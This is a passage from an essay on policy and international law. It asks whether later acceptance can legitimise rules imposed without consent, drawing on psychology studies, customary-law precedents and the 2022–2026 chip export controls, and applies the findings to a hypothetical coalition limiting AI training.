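Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 4,629 participants in all, reported in *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*. In one, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. The researchers told some that the tax was coming and others that it already applied. The first group was significantly angrier with the government. Neither group had any experience of the tax, so its success or failure can't explain the difference. The experiment's weakness is that nobody paid anything, and people may misjudge how angry a real tax would make them.

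### Changes of attitude within days

The psychologist Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three studies that tested the same effect on real events. A new rule usually takes time to show its benefits, so if people like it better within days of it taking effect, the benefits are probably not the reason. The sample sizes and dates here come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

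In her first study, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect and 50 others the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. This is weak evidence by itself, because the groups were small, Laurin recruited them through Facebook, and people who liked the ban may have been more willing to answer once it was law.

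In a second, larger study, Laurin asked smokers in Ontario what share of their smoking they did in various places, including the parks and restaurant patios where a new law would soon forbid it. She questioned 127 of them again two days before the law took effect and 121 two days after. The first group gave much the same answers as before, but the second reported that they had smoked less in those places than they had originally said. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the law would seem like less of a loss. They may instead have been reluctant to admit to smoking in places where it had just become illegal.

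In the third study, Laurin asked 621 Americans for their views of Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January, and within three days after it. She preregistered her analysis, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. Participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift didn't depend on whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of him. It also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

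Laurin's explanation is that people rationalise whatever they feel stuck with. Granulo and colleagues suggest instead that people dwell on what they will lose before a rule starts, and pay more attention to what society gains afterwards. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use later approval as evidence. People's later opinion of a rule is worse than their first if they have talked themselves into liking it. It may be better if they have noticed benefits they had overlooked, although the losses are no smaller just because people have stopped thinking about them.

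Neither effect is inevitable. In 2020, researchers randomly assigned 1,672 Americans to take a survey either in the week after the presidential election, while the result was unclear, or in the week after the main news organisations had declared Joe Biden the winner. According to PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (2022), many Republicans came to doubt the vote count instead of warming to the result. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) offers one reason why reactions differ. It found that people rationalise a restriction they regard as certain, but resent it more when they think it might not happen. So B's ministers may come to accept a limit that looks permanent but fight one that looks unlikely to last, whatever its merits.

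### People who never answer

Even an accurate survey covers only the people who respond. In the English hospital study, 1,570 patients were eligible, 778 agreed to a first interview, and the researchers reached 396 of those a year later. The 40% who thought their admission justified were therefore about 160 people. Among everyone eligible, the true figure would be 10% if all the missing patients had disapproved and 85% if they had all approved. It is probably nowhere near either extreme, but it depends heavily on the patients missing from the follow-up. The researchers thought the share might have been lower if they had reached everyone.

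The problem is worse in emergency medical trials that enrol unconscious patients, because many of those patients die. Suppose a trial enrols 100 people without consent. Forty die, 20 are too badly injured to interview or can't be found, and 36 of the other 40 say they are glad to have taken part. The researchers could truthfully report 90% approval, although only 36 of the 100 people have approved. Having survived also gives those interviewed a special reason to be pleased.

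Counting the patients who leave such a trial once researchers tell them about it doesn't solve the problem. By then they have usually had the experimental treatment. Leaving mostly spares them some further tests, so even a patient who is angry about what happened may not bother to leave.

Unlike a person in a follow-up study, a country can't die or move away, but a later survey may still miss some of its people. If the limit closes B's largest AI laboratory and half its engineers emigrate, a poll in B three years later won't include them. A small change in public opinion can also reverse the decision of B's parliament. A rise in support from 45% to 55% would be enough to turn B's refusal into consent, even though nearly half its voters still objected.

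### What B's approval would be evidence of

The coalition can reasonably expect some of B's opposition to fade. It has much less reason to promise that B will come to agree. The committed patients in Gardner's study are a reason for caution because, like B, they had refused and been overruled.

B's later approval, like a vote to join, is weak evidence for the limit if B would probably have approved even of a useless one. Suppose support in B climbs from 30% to 60% in three years, but support for useless limits typically climbs by 25 points in that time. Then only the extra five points count in favour of this limit. Nobody knows the real figure for limits on AI, but Laurin's and Granulo's results suggest that it is above zero. If the coalition's power produced the approval, it is also doubtful whether the approval should count as B's at all.

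Approval of a training limit would probably be even less informative than approval of a congestion charge. Drivers in Stockholm could see that the queues were shorter, but people in B can't see whether the limit prevented a catastrophe. Most of them can't see what benefits they lost either, because the models that might have provided them were never built. Support could therefore grow without anyone learning whether the limit was worth having.

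The coalition can get better evidence by paying for an independent poll in B before the limit begins and having the pollsters question the same people, including engineers, every year, even if they move. The pollsters should ask separately about the danger, the limit and the coalition, and publish how many people didn't answer.

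## Unilateral acts that became international law

If country B's government watches the coalition enforce its limit without objecting, its silence may help turn the limit into law, whereas poll answers from B's people have no legal effect. States have made law for one another in this way before, though some of their claims failed.

### From one state's claim to a general rule

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, customary international law can bind states that never signed anything. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out two requirements for a customary rule. First, there must be a general practice, which means that a wide and representative range of states behave consistently. Second, states must accept the practice as law, and not follow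 it only from courtesy or convenience. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but this is not a customary rule because they don't consider it legally required.

A new rule often begins with an act that existing law does not clearly allow. One state claims a right, and others protest, make the same claim or say nothing. Each state that makes the same claim adds to the practice. Silence can count as acceptance, or acquiescence, if a state that disagreed would have been expected to protest. If enough states object, no rule forms. The International Law Commission sets no minimum period for a rule to form, but it rejects the idea of "instant custom".

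It also notes that accepting a practice as law means believing it is law, not formally consenting to it. A government can therefore be bound by a custom it never agreed to, which falls well short of what Simmons requires for a right to rule.

### The continental shelf

On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman claimed for the United States the oil and minerals under the continental shelf off its coasts, the shallow seabed that surrounds a continent. His proclamation cited a worldwide need for new sources of petroleum (Centre for International Law, *1945 US Presidential Proclamation No. 2667*, 1945). The White House explained that techniques developed during the war had made it possible to reach resources beyond the three-mile limit (Truman Library, 1945). *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf* (Scharf, 2013) calls the claim a radical departure from existing law, under which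 states controlled only a narrow strip of coastal water.

Truman claimed less than he might have, leaving the water above the shelf open to all ships and promising to settle boundaries with neighbouring countries on equitable principles.

The Heritage Foundation (2024), an American think tank, reports that no country has ever challenged the claim. Several followed with similar claims, including Mexico within weeks, Britain for Jamaica and the Bahamas in 1948, and Saudi Arabia in 1949. Chile and Peru, which have narrow shelves, went much further in 1947 and claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, including the fish. The United States protested. Although the proclamation faced no legal challenges, Tran (2021) notes that it harmed American relations with Latin America.

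By 1951, other states had been copying Truman's proclamation for six years, but the arbitrator in a dispute over oil rights off Abu Dhabi found that the continental shelf doctrine was not yet an established rule. A 1958 convention then gave coastal states exclusive rights to explore the shelf and exploit its resources. In 1969, the International Court of Justice described the proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject and treated the basic right as custom. It did not treat the convention's method of drawing boundaries as custom, and refused to impose it on West Germany, which had signed the convention but not ratified it.

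The United States couldn't control how the law developed after it made its own claims. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gave every coastal state an economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, much like the zones the United States had protested against in the 1940s. President Reagan claimed one for the United States in 1983, although the country has never joined the convention. EBSCO's *Truman proclamations* reports that treaties and custom now recognise both the mineral claims and 200-mile fishery zones.

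Landlocked states had no shelf to claim. They lost access to resources that had been open to everyone in principle, though few of them could have drilled at sea in 1945. Their silence is only weak evidence that they thought the arrangement fair.

### Pollution in the Arctic

In 1969 an American tanker, the *Manhattan*, sailed through the Northwest Passage to test whether ships could carry Alaskan oil that way. Canada feared a spill in icy water, and in its Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act of 1970 it claimed the power to regulate all shipping up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coasts. O'Brien and Chapelli describe in *The Law of the Sea in the “Canadian” Arctic* how Canada also changed the terms on which it accepted the International Court's jurisdiction so that nobody could challenge the Act there. Canada's government argued that the existing law was inadequate and that a court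 could only apply that law. Even if that was true, the change left Canada as the judge of its own claim.

The United States objected within days. It said it would neither accept the claim nor acquiesce in it, and warned that other countries might claim similar powers for less reasonable purposes. Canada replied that the United States had itself helped make the law of the sea by acting alone, and cited the Truman Proclamation.

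The two governments and the Soviet Union, which also had a long Arctic coast, then negotiated article 234 of the 1982 convention. It lets coastal states make and enforce rules against pollution from ships in areas that ice covers for most of the year. Arctic Governance's *UNCLOS Article 234* notes that this supports regulation of the kind in Canada's Act. The authority extends up to 200 nautical miles, twice as far as Canada had first claimed. In return, the rules must not discriminate between countries, must have due regard to navigation and must be based on the best available scientific evidence.

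Article 234 did not declare that the Act had been lawful in 1970. The convention came into force only in 1994, and Canada ratified it in 2003. Canada had already withdrawn its restriction on the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, when it had less need for protection from a lawsuit.

Article 234 did not settle the dispute. The United States has protested against Canadian rules on transit through the Northwest Passage, according to UNCLOS Debate, and when Canada began requiring ships to report to it in 2010, the two countries disagreed about whether article 234 was a sufficient basis for the requirement. Melting ice may also weaken Canada's case, since the article applies only where ice covers the water for most of the year.

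In a 1988 agreement, the United States promised to seek Canada's consent before sending its icebreakers through waters that Canada claims. Both countries said the agreement did not change their legal positions. A state can therefore cooperate with a rule for practical reasons without conceding that anyone had the right to make it.

### Satellites overhead

A state controls the airspace above its territory, and foreign aircraft need permission to enter it. The Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite orbited over many countries without their permission, and no government protested.

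This suited the United States, which wanted to spy on the Soviet Union from orbit. Lai describes how the Eisenhower administration had planned to launch a harmless scientific satellite as part of a research programme, the International Geophysical Year. The administration hoped that nobody would object and that reconnaissance satellites could later rely on the precedent. A few days after *Sputnik*, an adviser told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the Americans a favour.

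The right to photograph other countries from space rests less on the silence of 1957 than on the United States and the Soviet Union both coming to want it. Soviet silence about a harmless satellite was hardly agreement to be spied on. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and in 1962 it proposed a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence. It dropped the proposal the following year, by which time it had spy satellites of its own.

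The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states freely explore and use space, and forbids any state to claim part of it as territory. As with the shelf, states agreed on the principle but not on exactly where it applies. They still disagree about where airspace ends and space begins, though Koroma (2011) reports that some put the boundary at about 80 to 110 kilometres above sea level.

In 1976 a group of equatorial states declared that they owned the parts of the geostationary orbit above them. A satellite in this orbit stays over the same point on the Earth. Other states rejected the claim. Several members, including Kenya and Uganda, had been colonies in 1957 and could not have protested then. Most international lawyers would say that existing custom binds new states anyway. This rule may be necessary for a stable legal system, but it makes it hard to describe custom as something every state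 has accepted.

### Libya's line across the Gulf of Sidra

In October 1973 Libya declared that the Gulf of Sidra, a wide bay on its Mediterranean coast, was under its complete sovereignty. The declaration, which the United Nations has published, barred foreign ships from entering without permission. The line Libya drew across the mouth of the gulf was more than 250 miles long, according to Bolcik. The 1958 convention on the territorial sea limited such lines to 24 nautical miles, except where a state had a historic claim to the bay.

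A historic claim requires a state to have exercised authority over the water openly and for a long time, while other states acquiesced. Libya struggled to meet both conditions. Other countries had treated the gulf as high seas, and Bolcik reports that none accepted the claim, including the Soviet Union, usually considered Libya's patron. The United States rejected it in early 1974 and sent warships into the gulf to assert its position. In August 1981 American fighters shot down two Libyan aircraft there. Country Studies notes that the American refusal to recognise the claim remained a recurrent source of conflict with Libya.

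American power only partly explains why Libya's claim failed, since Canada's claim succeeded despite American objections. Canada sought a limited power to prevent pollution, and other Arctic states could use the same power. Libya wanted to close an area that everyone had used, and few other states had a gulf they could close in the same way. If Libya's friends had accepted its claim, they would have given up their own access and gotten nothing in return.

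### When silence counts as acceptance

In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court held that Norway could enforce its system for measuring coastal waters against Britain, partly because Britain had kept silent about it. Norway measured its waters from straight lines joining its outermost islands and rocks, which reserved large areas of sea for Norwegian fishermen. It had used this method in a decree of 1869, but Britain did not formally protest until 1933. The facts were also well known, and other countries had tolerated the practice. Britain claimed that it had not known about the system, but the Court did not believe that a sea power with a strong interest in North Sea fishing could have overlooked it.

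The *Gulf of Maine* judgment of 1984 shows that a short silence may not count as consent. Canada had been issuing oil exploration permits in the gulf since 1964, treating a line midway between the two coasts as the boundary. An American official replied to a Canadian enquiry in 1965 without objecting to the line, and the United States did not protest clearly until 1969. Canada argued that the Americans had accepted the line. A chamber of the International Court described acquiescence as "tacit recognition manifested by unilateral conduct" that another state may interpret as consent. It found that American conduct had been too uncertain and inconsistent to meet that standard, and that a letter from a mid-level official could not bind the government on such a matter.

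The International Law Commission drew on the *Fisheries* case in its 2018 conclusions. Under conclusion 10(3), failure to react over time may be evidence that a state accepts a practice as law, provided that two conditions hold:

- *The circumstances called for a reaction.* The practice usually has to affect the silent state's own rights or interests. Silence means more if the practice is doing the state immediate harm.
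- *The state was able to react.* It must have known about the practice, or the practice must have been so public that we can assume it knew, and it must have had enough time and ability to respond.

These conditions are meant to exclude silence that has nothing to do with whether the practice is lawful. They resemble Simmons's view that silence is consent only when it is clearly a choice. Even so, the rule favours states with large foreign ministries. Critics of the draft warned that it could burden countries without the means to respond to every foreign measure that affects them.

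### States that keep objecting

Norway also benefited from its objections in the *Fisheries* case. Britain argued that a line across the mouth of a bay could be no more than ten miles long. The Court found that this was not a general rule, because too many states used other limits, and added that even if it were, it would not have applied to Norway, which had always opposed it.

Lawyers now call a state in Norway's position a persistent objector. Under conclusion 15, a state that objects while a customary rule is forming is exempt from the rule for as long as it maintains its objection. The United Nations commentary makes this exemption hard to get. The state must object clearly and tell other states, not just its own parliament. It must repeat the objection when silence would suggest it had accepted the rule, though it doesn't have to respond on every occasion. A state cannot gain the exemption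 by objecting after the rule exists.

A persistent objector can exempt itself from a rule but can't stop other states from making it. But if many states object, they may prevent the rule from forming.

If B wants to protect its position against the coalition, it should send a formal protest to the coalition and to other governments as soon as the coalition announces the limit, and repeat the protest whenever the coalition changes the limit. Critical speeches in B's parliament would not be enough. If B later cooperates with inspections, it can state, as Canada and the United States did in 1988, that it is not accepting the coalition's right to impose the limit.

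### Consent before and after the act

Custom concerns general rules. When one state has broken an obligation to another, the effect of the injured state's consent under the law of state responsibility depends on when that state gives it.

Under article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), valid consent prevents an act from being wrongful towards the state that gives it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A country that lets foreign airliners cross its territory, for example, has not agreed to let in military transports. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that a state may consent in advance or while the act is taking place. If it consents only afterwards, it loses the right to hold the other state responsible, because under article 45 it has either validly waived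 its claim or shown by its conduct that it has let the claim lapse.

Prior consent therefore keeps an act from being wrongful, like the gift in the earlier comparison, while subsequent consent only gives up a claim that already exists, like the cancelled loan. Other states injured by the act keep their own claims, because one state's consent doesn't count for another. International law gives late approval less effect than agency law does, under which a museum can ratify its buyer's purchase.

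The Commission also rejects hypothetical consent. A state must actually express its consent, and others may not presume it just because the state "would have consented if it had been asked". Consent can be implicit, however. In 1911 an arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly agreed to the British arrest of an Indian prisoner, Savarkar, on French soil, because a French gendarme had helped to seize him. The tribunal was generous about what one gendarme could agree to, but it relied on something he had actually done. The coalition would have no such act to rely on if it had only a theory about what B would want.

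Even in an emergency, a state that departs from an agreement must try to get the other side's consent. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour. Under a settlement, two of them had to stay on the Pacific island of Hao for three years unless both governments agreed they could leave. France took both home early without New Zealand's agreement. The arbitrators required France to show that the emergency was very exceptional, that France had returned to the agreed arrangement once it ended, and that France had tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent. They excused the removal of one agent, who had a real medical problem, but not France's failure to send him back afterwards. They did not excuse the removal of the other, who was pregnant but in no danger. New Zealand's later recognition of the emergency could have helped France, but only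 by showing that the emergency had existed.

A state doesn't lose its claim just because time passes. Australia had administered Nauru, a small Pacific island, while phosphate mining stripped much of its land. Nauru became independent in 1968 and sued Australia in 1989. Australia argued that Nauru had waived its claim and waited too long. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1992 because Nauru had raised the matter more than once, and in 1993 Australia agreed to pay. B could also bring a claim years later, particularly if it had kept complaining.

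The UN Security Council's treatment of Liberia is a harder case. In August 1990 a group of West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war without the Council's authorisation, which the UN Charter requires before regional organisations use force to impose peace. The Council praised the group's efforts in 1991 and again in 1992, when it imposed an arms embargo on Liberia that exempted the West African force. Some lawyers regard this as authorisation after the fact. But the Council never declared that the original intervention had needed its approval and now had it, and Liberia's president had asked for help before the troops arrived. The exemption clearly helped the force from 1992 onwards, but the legal status of the 1990 landing remained open to argument despite the Council's praise.

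### What this means for AI rules

The coalition may hope that its limit on training will become law, as claims to the continental shelf did. One way to judge its chances is to consider what would happen if other states copied it. After 1945 every coastal state could claim its own shelf, and after 1957 any state with a rocket could launch a satellite. If the coalition claims that a state may forbid AI training abroad when it controls something the trainers need, B can make the same claim. Suppose B mines most of the world's supply of a metal used in chips. It could cut off the coalition's laboratories until they stopped training models that B considered dangerous. The coalition would probably protest, as the United States did when Chile and Peru expanded on Truman's idea.

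A rule has better prospects if the coalition would accept it from others. The coalition might claim, for example, that a state may inspect imported AI systems for dangerous abilities, or that a state must warn its neighbours when a dangerous model escapes, much as Albania should have warned ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel. Limits set at a particular model size are less promising, because developers may get the same abilities from smaller models before a custom forms. The continental shelf rule took 13 years to go from proclamation to convention, and the Arctic rule took 12.

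The coalition also couldn't cite the many countries that have never trained a model above the limit. Under the 2018 conclusions, inaction counts as practice only if a state deliberately refrains, and most countries have never had enough chips to have a choice. A country that stays below the limit because it fears losing its chip supply doesn't show that it believes the law requires it to. Companies' conduct doesn't create custom either, so a promise by every major laboratory to respect the limit would matter only through how states responded to it.

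The coalition should be especially careful about treating silence as agreement. The 118 countries that had joined none of the seven AI initiatives the United Nations counted may have few officials who can work out how a training limit would affect them. If the coalition puts the limit in a technical annex, or sends it to chip suppliers in confidential letters, other governments may not know there is anything to protest. Silence would be much stronger evidence of agreement if it came from a country that had its own AI laboratories, received a clear notice and had a year to reply. But a country that depends on the coalition's chips might keep quiet even then, because it fears losing its supply, and it would stay below the limit for the same reason.

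If B later joins the scheme, the agreement should state what happens to its old claims. B might accept the limit from the date it joins and keep its claim for the three years before, or it might give up that claim in return for compensation. If the agreement is vague on this, the coalition could argue that B had acquiesced. Whichever B chooses, its signature would bind it only from then on, as article 234 bound the states that joined the convention.

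## Dutch and Japanese adoption of US chip export controls

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions the following year. The two countries were joining a restriction on China, which never agreed to it, so they were not quite in country B's position, even though they seemed to have accepted a unilateral rule. Their position began to look more like B's in 2026, when members of the US Congress proposed imposing stricter controls on Dutch and Japanese exports if the two governments did not adopt those controls themselves in time.

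### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that companies would need a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. Americans, including those working for foreign companies, also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips.

The Bureau justified the controls mainly on military and human-rights grounds. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. AI was relevant as a means to these ends, since it can guide weapons or help police track people. The Bureau did not claim to be protecting anyone from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national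 security adviser, had given a more competitive reason, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms make much of the remaining equipment. If the Dutch and Japanese firms kept selling to China, American firms would lose customers and the US controls would do little to slow China.

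An agreement among all the suppliers was hardly possible. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for agreeing on lists of sensitive goods, has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. So the United States acted first and negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan afterwards.

### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not publish a text, so outsiders can't check what each government promised or whether anyone promised to accept later American rules.

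On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would extend its own controls. Her three stated aims were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She did not mention China or ASML by name.

Since 2019, the Netherlands had barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The new regulation, which took effect on 1 September 2023, required licences for the best machines of an older type, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

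Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin layers of material on them and etching them. Exporters needed individual licences for most destinations, though not for 42 friendly countries and territories. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister, said Japan wanted to stop military use of its technology and had no particular country in mind.

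In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some DUV machines that the Dutch regulation had left out. A machine with any controlled American content needed an American licence if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country already controlled its export. The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring Dutch licences for two of these models, citing security risks. ASML then had to apply for export licences for them from The Hague instead of Washington.

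This made Dutch law stricter, but it also returned the decision on each sale to the Dutch government. If B likewise copied the coalition's limit into its own law partly to keep the coalition from applying it, the coalition could easily mistake this for approval.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Governments normally control the goods that leave their own territory. The United States also claims control over foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to foreign goods that may contain no American parts. It covers items made directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology.

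Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a chip with American equipment. A Dutch company puts the chip into the control unit of a machine it builds in the Netherlands, then sells the machine to a factory in Shanghai. No seller in this chain is in the United States, and the machine never goes there. The United States can still write a rule that requires its permission for the sale. The Dutch company would probably comply, because breaking American export law risks heavy penalties and could cut off its access to American parts and software.

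The United States used a version of this rule in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made abroad. In October 2022 it applied the rule to certain advanced chips and supercomputers, but not to chipmaking equipment in general, so it needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation. In December 2024 it extended the rule to such equipment and exempted exports from just over 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls it treated as comparable. South Korea and Taiwan, which are also American partners, were not exempted.

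The exemption spared the Dutch and the Japanese from American licensing, but it rested on the claim that the United States had the right to regulate their exports, which neither had conceded. A government can use such an exemption without accepting the claim behind it, much as Canada and the United States cooperated over icebreakers in 1988 without changing their legal positions.

### The MATCH Act

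The US government then made no substantive change to its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for over a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 36 to 8 on 22 April (BillTrack50, *HR8170*, 2026).

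Under the bill, American officials would first list the equipment that China and a few other countries can't yet make for themselves in large numbers and at comparable quality. They would then ask the allies that supply it to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If an ally had not done so by a deadline, the United States would have to impose its own controls on that ally's exports. The deadline and some of the terms changed between the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and a substitute that its sponsor offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

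| | Original bill, 2 April 2026 | Substitute text, 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt the controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to listed Chinese factories | Officials refuse licences | Officials normally refuse licences |
| Servicing at those factories | Officials refuse licences | Companies need a licence, which officials normally refuse |
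| Expiry of the Act | After five years | After five years |

Both versions define the goods they can cover so broadly that few modern machines would be excluded. The definition includes any foreign product with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, and any product with a chip presumably designed or made with American technology.

Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need frequent repairs, adjustments and software updates. The 2022 rule prevents American toolmakers from doing this work in advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do it, even for machines they could no longer sell there. The bill's supporters see this as a gap in the controls and an unfair advantage for foreign competitors.

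The text leaves allies little to negotiate about. The United States could extend the deadline only if an ally was already taking steps towards controls at least as strict as those Washington would otherwise impose. It also could not use the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. If an ally adopted the controls and later weakened them, American officials would have to restore US controls within 60 days. Under the substitute, the Commerce Department would also write directly to the heads of foreign equipment companies to explain their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. A Dutch company would then receive orders from Washington on a matter its own government had decided differently.

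Leading lawmakers set out to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the lawmakers needed on 3 December 2026. The same people said that companies would need permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how often officials grant permission. The MATCH Act was then likely to become law, but Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence package.

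### Objections from the allies

Dutch ministers had been trying to stop the bill for months. By late June, cabinet members were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). On 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, citing Reuters). The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

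EU trade ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that the EU shared the American goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology and had acted on it, but that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who joined by video. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US* reports that Greer was willing to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress.

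France and Ireland were among the governments that supported the Dutch. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that every EU instrument remained available, though France would not react impulsively. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats his remark. The newspaper has an obvious interest in a quarrel among American allies, but Forissier's caution matches other accounts of the French position.

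In early December the Dutch cabinet wrote to Congress, as the Dutch parliament had already done. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unwise, and unnecessary given "existing rules and agreements", according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. He also objected on principle to Washington intervening in foreign companies, and said Europe should decide its own economic future. He would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's machines, which American chipmakers also need, as leverage. Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

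Japan has at least as much money at stake, since Hindustan Times reports that Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. But the Dutch can't object on Japan's behalf. Japanese silence about the bill wouldn't amount to acceptance either, because a proposal in another country's legislature hardly requires a formal protest.

The Dutch objections are also partly financial. Zhang puts China's share of ASML's net sales in 2025 at 29.1%, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33%. The higher figure probably covers only machine sales, whereas net sales also include servicing. ASML expects China's share of net sales to fall to about 20% in 2026.

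The Dutch held this position on sovereignty before the MATCH Act existed. In November 2022, two months before the understanding in Washington, Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands would not copy the American restrictions one for one. Her statement is evidence against the suspicion that a government with that much to lose may have appealed to sovereignty only out of self-interest.

### The aim, the rule and the right to make it

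The Dutch government and the EU accept one American aim, keeping advanced chipmaking technology out of foreign weapons. Schreinemacher gave this reason for the Dutch controls in 2023, Nishimura gave a similar one for Japan's, and Šefčovič repeated the point while attacking the MATCH Act.

The Dutch and Japanese governments don't necessarily accept every aim that American politicians have added since. The MATCH Act's statement of purposes mentions the military uses of AI and a "level playing field" for companies, but not human rights. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release, describes the bill as part of an effort to keep America ahead in an "AI Arms Race" and quotes its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, on protecting American workers and innovation. The Dutch said in 2023 that they wanted to preserve their own technological leadership.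 A rule that weakens ASML while protecting its American competitors would serve only the American aim.

The Netherlands and Japan accepted the American rule only in part. They adopted controls on much of the same equipment but let their companies keep servicing machines in China, and the Dutch did not require export licenses for some DUV machines until 2024. Both governments could therefore truthfully say they had joined the controls, but American politicians could fairly complain that the allies' versions were weaker.

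The Dutch never accepted that the United States had the right to set the rule for everyone. They passed their own regulations and issue their own licences, and when Washington claimed control over more ASML machines, they brought those machines under Dutch law. Japan also acted under its own law. Both governments agreed that controls were justified, in the earlier sense that there were good reasons for them, but not that Washington had legitimate authority over their exports.

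### Reasons of their own

A defender of the American approach could answer that this hardly matters, because the United States acted, the allies looked at its reasons and found them good, and China can no longer buy certain machines. If the allies' agreement was sincere, it is evidence that the controls were worthwhile.

How good this evidence is depends on why the allies agreed. Neither government had announced controls of this breadth before the United States acted, and both did so within about two months of the Washington talks. Even the Dutch decision of 2019 on the most advanced machines followed American lobbying, which Reuters described in detail the next year. The Netherlands and Japan would probably not have adopted these controls in 2023 if nobody had asked them to. (Whether American pressure amounted to a threat or an offer is a separate question.)

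But a government can have good reasons for a decision it made only because somebody pushed. Schreinemacher's concern about dependence reflected Dutch and European interests, and she had to defend the decision to the Dutch parliament.

A minister's published reasons are weak evidence of her government's motives, because few ministers would tell parliament that they were giving in to a stronger ally. The Dutch and Japanese controls themselves are slightly better evidence. If both governments had only been obeying the United States, they might have copied the American list and the ban on servicing. Their narrower rules suggest that they judged the risks for themselves, conceded as little as they could, or both. It is hard to tell how much each contributed without the text of the January understanding.

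### What 2023 shows about 2026

The allies' adoption of particular controls on particular machines is not consent to the bill's new controls, though the bill's supporters could argue that the allies have already accepted the principle and that only the details are new. In international law, consent covers only what a state agreed to. A government that agreed to license ASML's best DUV machines has not agreed to block sales of most of the others, or repairs to the ones it already allowed ASML to sell.

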